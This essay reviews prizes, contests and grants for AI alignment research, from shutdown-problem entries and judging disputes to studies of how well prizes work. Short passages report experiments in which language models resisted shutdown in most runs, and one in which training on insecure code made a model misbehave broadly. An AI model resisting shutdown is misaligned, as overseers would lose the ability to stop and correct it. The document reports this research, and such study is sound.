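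After ordinary fine-tuning, four models gave something up to influence shutdown in 86% to 98% of their answers. After Thornley's kind of training, they did so in 66% to 93%, and in 45% to 73% where they had little to gain from it. The models had trained only on direct choices between shutdown times, so some of the effect carried over to gambles. But in most answers in the main test, the models still gave something up to stay on longer, and the team had only asked them to choose between written options.

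Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that the theorems show much about catastrophic risk, because they leave out what happens when a person asks an agent to stop. A dog that would rather eat something disgusting may still drop it when told to. An AI could also infer from a request that carrying on would be dangerous, and would take this into account if it cared about people. This is a fair criticism of using the theorems alone to predict disaster, but it matters less for POST, which Thornley and his colleagues intend as a failsafe for agents that have learned the wrong goals and may not care what people want.

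Thorstad also finds the experimental evidence thin. In the most thorough test he discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models math problems and warned them partway through that their next request would trigger shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% or less for the OpenAI models but only to 72% for Grok 4. Google DeepMind researchers later eliminated the resistance in three models by strengthening the instruction and explaining how to comply or why the shutdown was happening.

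Thorstad also argues that POST makes agents perform worse. For example, a grid world might last two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects more coins. A POST agent presses it only half the time, even if the extra steps are worth a thousand coins. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful in the everyday sense, but his group has not yet tested this.

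### The other winning entries

Ruthenis argued that an AI tends to learn something that usually leads to its training goal, not the goal itself. Evolution, for example, selected people for passing on their genes, and they ended up loving their children. An AI's existing values also affect what it learns next, so researchers may have to predict its development one step at a time. Wentworth didn't find the proposed mathematical framework particularly promising but thought the entry showed an unusually strong grasp of the problem.

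De Font-Reaulx started from the fact that people can predict one another's preferences about things nobody has considered. He thought they can do this because values form a hierarchy, in which a person wants one thing because it leads to another. An AI that learned the hierarchy could work out preferences that nobody had told it. Wentworth called the idea novel but noted that it had received little technical development. De Sousa proposed simplifying an AI's internal workings in stages, checking each stage against the one before, until the result was small enough to examine exhaustively.

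Nelson wanted to make shutdown attractive to the agent. If the agent is unsure what its goal should be, it may prefer to be switched off, corrected and redeployed, because the corrected version will do better. Nelson acknowledged that this incentive disappears if the agent becomes certain of its goal.

Perez's team submitted a method for using language models to write tests of other language models. The team used it to produce 154 sets of questions and found, among other things, that training on human feedback made models express a greater desire to avoid shutdown. Thornley's paper cites this result as a reason to take the shutdown problem seriously.

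### Newcomers and insiders

Perez, Ringer, Lukosiute and Nguyen did their work at Anthropic and released it in December 2022, about a month after the contest opened, so the prize almost certainly did not prompt it. Perez had advised the contest, so the organizers divided the award among the other three. This dealt with the conflict of interest, but a prize advertised to outsiders still went to research done at a leading AI company.

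Ruthenis was already writing about alignment on LessWrong. Thornley was a trained philosopher, and by the time his paper appeared he was working at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford. Few philosophers had studied the problem he took up, and he has kept working on it since, most recently at MIT. Of all the final prizes, his has the clearest connection to later research. De Font-Reaulx wrote that his ideas needed to engage more with existing alignment work, which suggests that he was fairly new to it. The results announcement gives no affiliations, so it is hard to tell what backgrounds Snyder, de Sousa and Nelson had.

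One of the $1,000 honorable mentions went to Jan Betley, who later led a widely discussed 2025 study in which training a language model to write insecure code made it behave badly on unrelated subjects. He might have entered the field without the award. Publicity was still a weakness, even with Open Philanthropy's money. One reader congratulated the winners and said he had never heard of the competition.

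### How the panel looked to machine-learning researchers

A machine-learning researcher called Jan objected to the choice of judges as soon as the contest opened. He liked the idea of the contest and expected the judges to do well, but he had looked up the four of them and found only one first-author paper at a leading machine-learning conference among them. He wrote that an academic outside the alignment community would think it had hundreds of thousands of dollars but couldn't find one senior researcher to take its ideas seriously.

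Sam Bowman agreed, saying that large sums, subjective criteria and judges from a small circle would look "pretty fishy" to established researchers. He expected this to cancel out a significant part of the benefit, even if the judging was fair and the entries were good. Bowman was helping with another contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, which he admitted raised some of the same concerns. Its organizers had tried to reduce them with more precise criteria, a larger and more varied panel, and outside reviewers.

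The organizers answered that few people had thought seriously about either problem, and that their judges included researchers who were first authors on the main papers about both. They considered the panel's credentials reasonable, though not outstanding, and said that several machine-learning researchers had seen the plans without calling them extremely strange. The contest wasn't mainly for established academics. The organizers would have preferred precise criteria too, but thought nobody had yet defined the problems well enough to write any.

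Jan was unconvinced. He guessed more than 60% of the people in his lab would react as he and Bowman had described. Koen Holtman, who had written several papers on corrigibility, added that calling a 500-word essay contest a research contest might offend actual researchers. He also associated Soares and Wentworth with the view that alignment needs a scientific revolution, and wondered how they would treat less radical proposals. Holtman believed researchers had largely solved the technical side of corrigibility and the remaining problem was getting companies to use the solutions. Another commenter replied that Holtman's proofs covered simplified models and did not show how to train a real system with the same properties.

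Thornley's later career partly answers the critics. *Philosophical Studies* published his theorems, a machine-learning journal published the first experiments, and the ICLR machine-learning conference lists *Towards Shutdownable Agents* on its site. The judges had evidently picked work that academic reviewers could respect. But Jan and Bowman were worried about people who would look at the panel and stay away, and one philosopher's success is little evidence about them. The organizers' point about their audience is also weaker than it seems, since students in machine-learning labs are likely to ask their supervisors whether a contest is worth entering.

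### Paying for corrigibility work in advance

A fund for the same subject opened in 2026. According to *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026), it planned to give away at least $200,000 that year, roughly half as grants for proposed work and half as prizes for completed work. Most of the idea came from a conversation with Peter McCluskey, a longtime donor to alignment research, who provided money. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, houses the fund, and a MIRI researcher manages it as a volunteer.

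The manager looks for good work and accepts tips, so nobody has to apply for the prizes. The same piece can win more than once, including in later years if the fund continues. The fund resembles the recognition side of the AI Alignment Prize, except that MIRI staff, who won nearly half of that prize's money, can't receive anything from this fund.

The first grant round drew over 100 applications asking for about $2.5 million. *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1* lists eight grants worth $132,000.

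| Grantee | Background | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Kahn | Graduate student with no substantial public work on the topic | $35,000 |
| Jared Glover | Founder of a robotics company, changing careers | $20,000 |
| Florian Dietz | Independent alignment researcher | $20,000 |
| Xuanyi Wang and Shuo Li Liu | Philosophy graduate and economist | $20,000 |
| Rubi Hudson | Author of a paper on corrigibility, starting a research group | $20,000 |
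| Alfaxad Eyembe | AI engineer making games about corrigibility | $12,500 |
| Ben Saudek | Undergraduate in mathematics and philosophy | $3,000 |
| Nick R. | Physician | $1,500 |

Everyone except Dietz and Hudson was new to alignment or moving into it, and these newcomers received $92,000, about 70% of the money. The manager accepted that many of them might produce little of importance, but saw their large share as a good sign because bringing in outsiders was one of the fund's main purposes.

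A grant lets someone without savings do the work, whereas the Awards paid only after people had written their entries. Making grants also gave the manager a chance to improve the projects. Glover, Eyembe, and Wang and Liu all revised weak or unfocused first proposals after talking to him. But he had to judge applicants by their promise. He rejected most applications fairly quickly and used an AI model to check his verdicts. Many applications read as if a chatbot had written them, and he counted this against the applicants. He knew this could hurt talented outsiders who didn't know how to write a good proposal.

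The contest's judges could ignore such signals and read the argument. Snyder's result is easy to check regardless of who wrote it, and a grantmaker who saw only a promise to find an impossibility proof would have had much less to evaluate. The fund tries to get both advantages by offering a grant to start a project and a prize if it turns out well. Its grantees had only begun work in the autumn of 2026, so it is too early to compare their results with the contest's.

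## Prizes for forum posts and student explanations: measured effects and costs

In April 2022, EA UC Berkeley, a group of students interested in effective altruism (EA), announced a contest for explanations of existing alignment research rather than new ideas. EA is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. According to *Calling for Student Submissions* (2022), each entrant had to choose a confusing piece of alignment research and write a distillation, meaning a clearer explanation with a new example or application. The suggested reading included ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge. First prize was $2,500, and the smallest prizes were $250.

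### Paying students to explain alignment research

The organizer wanted to reach computer science students who had never heard of alignment, and to help students find out whether the work suited them. Only students and recent graduates could enter. A reader asked her to admit self-taught researchers too, but she refused because she wanted students to feel they had an advantage. The rule also meant that entrants didn't have to compete with professionals, which had put people off the AI Alignment Prize.

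Five people who worked in alignment judged the entries, with two judges scoring each one. They gave marks for depth of understanding, clarity, concision, originality and accessibility. They could also add any number of points for a strength the other categories didn't cover, and they gave an overall rating out of 10, independent of the rest of the rubric.

The organizer divided each score by that judge's average, so a 50 from a judge who averaged 40 became 1.25. This corrects for generous judges but not for judges who use more of the scale. If one judge's scores run from 20 to 60 and another's from 36 to 44, and both average 40, their top entries get 1.5 and 1.1. Nineteen entries scored above both judges' averages. The organizer ranked all of these entries' adjusted scores in one list, added each entry's two positions and gave the best prizes to the lowest totals. She also looked again at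 entries the judges disagreed on.

One reader worried that an explanation could look good while containing mistakes that only a specialist would notice. Using judges from the field reduced this risk. The organizer kept the judges' names private before the contest, partly so that entrants wouldn't write to please a particular judge.

The contest drew 48 entries from 26 universities, nearly half the number of entries the AI Alignment Prize had received in four rounds. Seventeen won money. At the advertised amounts for first and second place, the prizes totaled $9,000, or about $190 per entry. Adam Khoja of Berkeley came first with an explanation of John Wentworth's research program on what kinds of agents selection processes tend to produce. Gabriel Wu of Harvard came second with an explanation of small changes that fool a neural network when applied to almost any image.

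Publicity took a lot of work. The organizer hired two students part-time to advertise at Berkeley, where 30 people registered interest and five entered. Two of the five had found the contest through flyers. A staffed table with a banner attracted nobody, probably because students were busy with final exams.

The organizer spent 60 to 80 hours on the contest and other people spent about 70 more, or roughly three hours per entry, not counting the students' own time. She thought this worthwhile if it led a few more people into alignment careers, and there were some early signs that it might. Most of the Berkeley entrants had no previous contact with her group, and one of them won $500. A couple of the new people joined its summer reading groups or came to social events, and one was about to attend an effective altruism conference. People running other events asked for the winners' names so they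 could invite them. After consulting Wentworth, the organizer reported that Khoja was at about the right level for SERI MATS, a program that pairs aspiring alignment researchers with mentors.

All of this was known within months of the contest. It shows that a small prize can find capable students and introduce them to the field, but a student who attends a reading group may still choose another career. An earlier, smaller contest at Berkeley had similar results. It drew only seven entries, but the organizer met two talented computer science students who were new to AI safety and wanted to learn more.

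### Whether winning made people post more

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had better data on what authors did after winning. For several years it awarded the Forum Prize for posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. A panel of four to six judges usually chose three to five winning authors a month. CEA hoped the prize would encourage more of the writing it wanted to see, and thought this would most likely happen through winners posting more often.

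To test this, CEA took every prize it had awarded and calculated the average time between the winner's posts in the six months before the award and in the six months after it. For comparison, it did the same for authors who had never won but had written a post that scored more than 50 karma, the forum's measure of readers' approval. The main result was a ratio:

average gap between posts afterward / average gap between posts beforehand

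An author who went from posting every 30 days to posting every 20 would have a ratio of 0.67. If the prize had made people write more, the winners' ratios would have been lower than the other authors'. CEA found no such difference, either in the ratios or in the change in days.

Winners were pleased, but few said the prize made them want to write more, even when CEA asked them directly. A staff member who had interviewed dozens of users and surveyed hundreds believed the prize inspired very few people. CEA stopped awarding it and planned to try other incentives, such as prizes for new authors and contests on particular topics. A creative writing contest had already seemed to generate much more engagement.

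The comparison group was sensible, because people who have just written a popular post may change their habits whether or not they win anything. But how often winners post is a poor measure of what a prize does. Several forum users pointed out that the incentive should work before anybody wins. One had put more work into a post because of the prize. Another had done the same and had become less likely to publish, because better posts take longer to write. That would be a failure by CEA's measure, even if the forum improved. The study also couldn't detect people who wrote in the hope of winning but didn't win, or people who wrote because a winning post had inspired them.

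The interviews are also imperfect evidence, because users can misjudge their own motives. One user had told CEA that the prize didn't motivate him, but later decided he had been wrong. He hadn't admitted to himself that he hoped for a prize, because hoping for one felt arrogant. Another user said this wasn't true of them. The judges' past votes couldn't show whether posts had improved, because the judges only approved or rejected posts and the number of approvals stayed about the same. A year earlier, a user had suggested that CEA randomize some part of the prize to measure its effect, which would have given a more reliable answer.

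A staff member also remembered authors who became more willing to post after winning, and suspected that self-doubt kept more people from posting than lack of money did. So the prize may have helped some authors, but the study gives good reason to doubt that small, regular awards get existing writers to write much more. The clearest effect of the AI Alignment Prize was also limited, since it got Kosoy and Garrabrant to finish one piece each.

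### Research on larger prizes

In a 2022 review commissioned by Open Philanthropy, *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird found only a handful of studies that made a convincing attempt to work out what would have happened without the prize. Williams (2012), in *Innovation inducement prizes*, pointed out that earlier research had paid little attention to how to evaluate such prizes.

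The largest study the review covers is about recognition prizes. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, collected 405 scientific prizes, awarded 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007, and linked them to more than 11,000 research topics. They matched each topic with five others in the same discipline that had grown at the same rate over the previous ten years. They matched on six measures, including numbers of papers, citations and new researchers. Their measure of the difference after the prize is

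Δ = log(size of the prizewinning topic) − log(average size of the matched topics)

After ten years, Δ for papers was 0.335, so the prizewinning topics were producing about 40% more papers than the matched ones (e^0.335 ≈ 1.40). They also had 37% more new entrants, nearly half of whom were publishing their first paper. In a subset of 2,853 topics with US government health funding, differences in funding didn't explain the growth.

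Jin and colleagues don't claim that the prizes caused this growth. Judges may be good at noticing topics that are about to take off, and matching on past growth can't rule that out. The link between prize and topic is also loose, because a topic counts as prizewinning if the winner had published at least ten papers on it. Still, if prizes cause even part of this effect, they can bring people to a subject who never enter a contest. The gap was between 17% and 30% after five years, depending on the measure, and between 25% and 55% after ten. The AI Alignment Prize lasted fourteen months and had far less prestige than the awards in this study, which include the Turing and Wolf prizes.

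The best evidence on inducement prizes comes from contests for farm machinery. In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2011), Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas studied the contests that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held from 1839 to 1939. Inventors entered 15,032 machines and won 1,986 awards. The society announced a year ahead which kinds of machine would receive prizes and how much it would pay. Engineers then tested the entries, for example by measuring the force needed to pull each plow. In 1877 the society offered a gold medal for a machine that could bind sheaves, but withheld it because none of the entries worked well enough. The American inventor Cyrus McCormick won it the next year with an improved machine.

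According to Kudymowa and colleagues, doubling the number of cash awards while holding their average value constant was associated with 33% more entrants, while raising the average value was associated with slightly fewer. Each extra medal was associated with 11% more entrants. The cash covered only about a third of the sale price of one winning machine, but a medal was good advertising. Entrants who weren't members of the society paid a fee, which they got back if the judges considered the machine new, whether or not it worked. This discouraged frivolous entries without penalizing ambitious ones.

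It is harder to show that the prizes produced more inventions, because the society may have offered them for machines that inventors were already improving. Between 1856 and 1872, however, it rotated the prizes among three groups of machines on a fixed schedule, so the timing didn't depend on which technology was advancing fastest. In those years, a gold medal was associated with 12% to 15% more patents in its category, while doubling the prize money was associated with only 1% more. Over the whole century, most of the estimated effects on patents were not statistically significant. Inventors might also have neglected other machines to compete for the prizes. The working paper concluded that such switching could not explain the increase in patents, but the published version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (2012), attributes part of the increase to it.

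The Royal Society of Arts had a worse experience with prizes. Khan (2017), in *Prestige and Profit*, matched several thousand of its prizes from 1750 to 1850 with patent records. The society at first refused to reward patented inventions, and inventors with valuable ideas tended to patent them and leave the prizes to others. Khan reports that the society eventually called its efforts "futile" and turned to campaigning for better patent laws. Alignment arguments can't be patented, so alignment prizes don't face this exact problem, but they might face a similar one if the strongest researchers can get a salary or a grant and have no need to compete.

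### Who enters, and who comes back

Kudymowa and colleagues also describe experiments and comparisons that vary the design of a contest:

| Contest | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-day programming contest with over 500 developers | A $1,000 prize or no cash | Cash nearly doubled performance, and the most skilled responded most |
| Software contest with 184 participants | One winner or ten, for the same total | One large prize led to more novel work |
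| Two innovation contests in a row | One winner or twenty, for the same total | One large prize led to better ideas the first time and worse ideas the second |
| Nearly 10,000 programming competitions | Number of competitors, from 10 to 20 | With more rivals, each person tried less hard, but the best answers to very uncertain problems improved |
| 166 scientific problems posted online | How far the solver's expertise was from the problem | Outsiders were more likely to succeed |

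The pair of successive contests most closely resembles the AI Alignment Prize. Half the people in the twenty-prize version returned for the second contest, compared with 37% in the single-winner version. People who won nothing in the first contest put noticeably less effort into the second. The fall in entries after the first two rounds of the AI Alignment Prize fits these results, though many other things could have caused it. ARC and the Berkeley organizer gave prizes to about a third of their entrants or fewer, which should have discouraged fewer people, but neither repeated its contest to test this.

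The success of outsiders supports the idea behind the AI Alignment Awards. But companies posted those 166 problems because they needed a specific answer and could recognize one, while an outsider to alignment first has to learn what would count as an answer.

Prizes can also concentrate attention. In one study of scientific awards, 64% of winners had won two prizes and 14% had won at least five. Another study found that after someone received a prestigious medical research appointment, colleagues on neighboring topics were cited less, unless the topic had been very obscure. Alignment was obscure enough in 2018 that prize winners probably drew little attention away from anyone else.

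Kudymowa and colleagues judged that, on balance, prestige motivates entrants more than money does. Slepnev held the same view when he closed the AI Alignment Prize. Their evidence is mixed, as the first experiment in the table shows. A reader commenting on the forum copy of *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation* suggested that cash may matter more in small contests on unglamorous problems. The reply was that the review had focused on large prizes and couldn't establish what works best for small ones.

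Building a prize's prestige also costs money. James English, who wrote a book about cultural prizes, told the consulting firm McKinsey that a sponsor might expect a $50,000 prize to cost $60,000 or $75,000 a year to run, when the real figure could be $500,000 or more. Most of the difference goes to publicizing the prize and persuading people to enter.

### The cost to people who lose

A contest's budget leaves out the time of everyone who enters. Erich Grunewald made a rough estimate of that time for the Cause Exploration Prizes, in which Open Philanthropy asked for new problems that it might fund. He put it in a comment under Wildeford (2022), in *Notes on how prizes may fail and how to reduce the risk*. He assumed 143 entries, each of which took about 27 hours to research and write and 1.4 hours to judge:

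- writing: 143 × 27 = 3,861 hours
- judging: 143 × 1.4 ≈ 200 hours
- total: about 4,060 hours, or two years of full-time work

Grunewald called these off-the-cuff guesses and gave a range of 1.2 to 3.6 years. By his figures, the entrants did 95% of the work. The AI Alignment Prize paid an average of $600 per entry across roughly 100 entries. If those entries took as long, that is about $22 per hour of work, though most entrants received nothing.

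Two years of work may still be worthwhile. One reader thought it seemed fine for something as important as choosing causes. Another argued that one person working for two years wouldn't have produced as many perspectives, and that the losing entries might be useful later. Some of the hours would otherwise have gone to something less useful, though this isn't always the case. In a separate discussion, someone described spending a few hours on an entry for CEA's creative writing contest because he felt he ought to "buy a raffle ticket". He missed the deadline and thought he could have done more good with the time. He recommended narrower contests, which would tempt fewer people away from work that suits them better.

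Wildeford listed the main ways a prize can fail. The prize may be too small given the odds of winning. Even if the average payment is fair, few people can afford to risk their income, and many can't pay their living costs while they work on an entry. Organizers often think they have explained what they want when they haven't. Entrants also risk doing good work that the judges don't consider good.

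If a contest offers $5,000 and an entrant with a 10% chance of winning needs 30 hours, the average return is $500, or about $17 an hour, but nine out of ten such entrants get nothing. Wildeford suggested calculating the hourly return in advance and raising the prize if necessary. He also recommended smaller awards for partial progress and start-up money for promising entrants. The two-prize design raised when the AI Alignment Prize closed would have paid unfunded authors more, but only after they had done the work.

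Wildeford thought that organizers should spend a lot of time deciding and explaining what they want. One reader instead preferred criteria as vague as possible, arguing that people have unexpectedly valuable ideas and narrow rules make them write something else. The AI Alignment Prize used similarly vague criteria, and Kosoy's agenda is an example of what this approach can produce. The drawback is that entrants can't tell beforehand whether 30 hours of work has any chance of winning.

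Another reader said that her fear of publishing something really poor outweighed the possible gain, and that she would be more likely to enter if most people wouldn't see her work. The AI Alignment Prize required entries to be public, which may have deterred cautious beginners. But people with no reputation yet may value the chance of recognition more than the cash.

### A billion-dollar alignment prize

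Holden Karnofsky once floated a prize of about $1 billion for alignment, though he meant the figure mainly to show that prizes could use a lot of money. A famous problem with a huge reward might attract brilliant mathematicians and computer scientists who would never apply for an alignment job. Donors would pay the full amount only for a solution.

One attempt to work out the costs, from autumn 2022, used the Millennium Prizes for seven problems in mathematics as a yardstick. It started from a guess that people had spent a million hours on one of them, the question of whether P equals NP, and multiplied by seven. For comparison, the total time anyone had spent on AI safety came to about 3.1 million hours. The middle estimate was that an alignment prize would attract one fortieth as much work as the Millennium Prizes:

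- hours attracted: 7,000,000 / 40 = 175,000, or about 6% of all the work on AI safety up to then
- cost with a $1 billion prize: about $5,700 an hour
- cost with a $100 million prize that attracted the same people: about $570 an hour

In an optimistic case with a 5% chance, the prize would attract ten times as many hours at a tenth of the cost per hour. The investigator spent only about 16 hours on the project and came to regard the Millennium Prizes as a poor comparison, because they have a standing among mathematicians that an alignment prize would lack. The comparison is also flawed because mathematicians were working on P versus NP long before it carried a prize and would have continued without one, so most of those seven million hours can't be credited to the money.

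The main obstacle was finding a suitable question. Kudymowa and colleagues report a common rule that prizes work best when the goal is clear but the way to reach it is not. The judges of the sheaf-binding machines could see whether the sheaves were bound. In alignment, a test such as "these five researchers liked it" would be unlikely to persuade an outside mathematician to spend years on a problem. Researchers also disagreed about which questions mattered most, and by one estimate, no more than five people were systematically comparing research agendas to find out.

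The FTX Future Fund, a donor at the time, had suggested some more precise targets. One was to explain completely how a neural network the size of GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, works. Another was to make image classifiers almost impossible to fool without lowering their ordinary accuracy. Judges could check a classifier's accuracy fairly easily, but someone could win that prize without making progress on the problem of a deceptive, highly capable AI. A very large prize needs a question that is both precise and important.

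Organizers of small contests had the same difficulty. *Up to $500 for alignment contest ideas* offered people money for proposing questions. One sample question asked why an AI trained by Christiano's iterated amplification might be misaligned, and what assumptions would prevent it. That question suits a student essay, but an outsider could not verify the answer.

One suggestion in the forum discussion of the review was to choose the type of contest by how exact the goal is. The sponsor can leave a prize for an exact goal open until someone reaches it, but if the goal is vague, the sponsor can set a deadline and reward the best entry, at the risk that none is any good. Nearly all the alignment contests have had deadlines. Offering a billion dollars for the best essay submitted by a deadline would be absurd, so a prize that large has to wait for a better-defined question.

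A large prize for a badly chosen problem could also make the field look frivolous, send thousands of people in a useless direction, or interest them in making AI more capable. Funding for this kind of work also shrank soon after the investigation.

### Grants for outsiders and essays by machines

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its partners have since used grants to recruit outsiders on a large scale. They launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the total has grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The partners also include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

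The first call drew over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and team strength, and invited 101 full proposals. They helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a board made the final decisions. Sixty projects received funding, about 7% of the applications and 59% of the shortlist.

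One grant went to a group that includes the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT. They study how rules and information shape people's incentives, and will apply this to AI systems, whose designers can deliberately make them forget things. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. Established academics like these probably wouldn't have written a speculative essay for a chance at $5,000. A grant lets them pay for staff and computing.

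Applying for grants also wastes time, since more than 700 applications to the Alignment Project received no funding. But a short first application limits the time lost, and rejected applicants haven't yet done the research. One commenter in the forum discussion of prizes expected contests to be better than grants when a funder can't easily identify suitable people or can't tell whether they are really trying. UK AISI had plenty of identifiable candidates, since hundreds of institutions applied. A prize would make more sense for an unknown student with one good idea.

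Organizers of current essay contests on related subjects have to decide whether to allow AI writing. Hyperstition for Animals asks for essays arguing that AI should care about animals, which it publishes online so that future models will learn from them. It bans both AI-generated and AI-assisted writing. The *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026), organized by Zachary Goodsell and AI Alignment Awards winner Thornley, instead requires that AI write most of each essay and that entrants report how they produced it. It accepts up to three essays per entrant on any philosophical topic, with a deadline of October 31, 2026. The three main prizes total $6,000, and another $5,000 is for creative methods. The judges include the philosophers David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves.

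If AI does most of the writing, entrants risk much less of their time, but the judges still have to read everything. By Grunewald's figures, judging is about 5% of the total work. It would be almost a third if an entry took three hours to write instead of 27. A contest that anyone can enter in an afternoon may also get many more entries. Slepnev and Mowshowitz gave feedback on drafts, which would be much harder to do if each person could produce several essays in a day.
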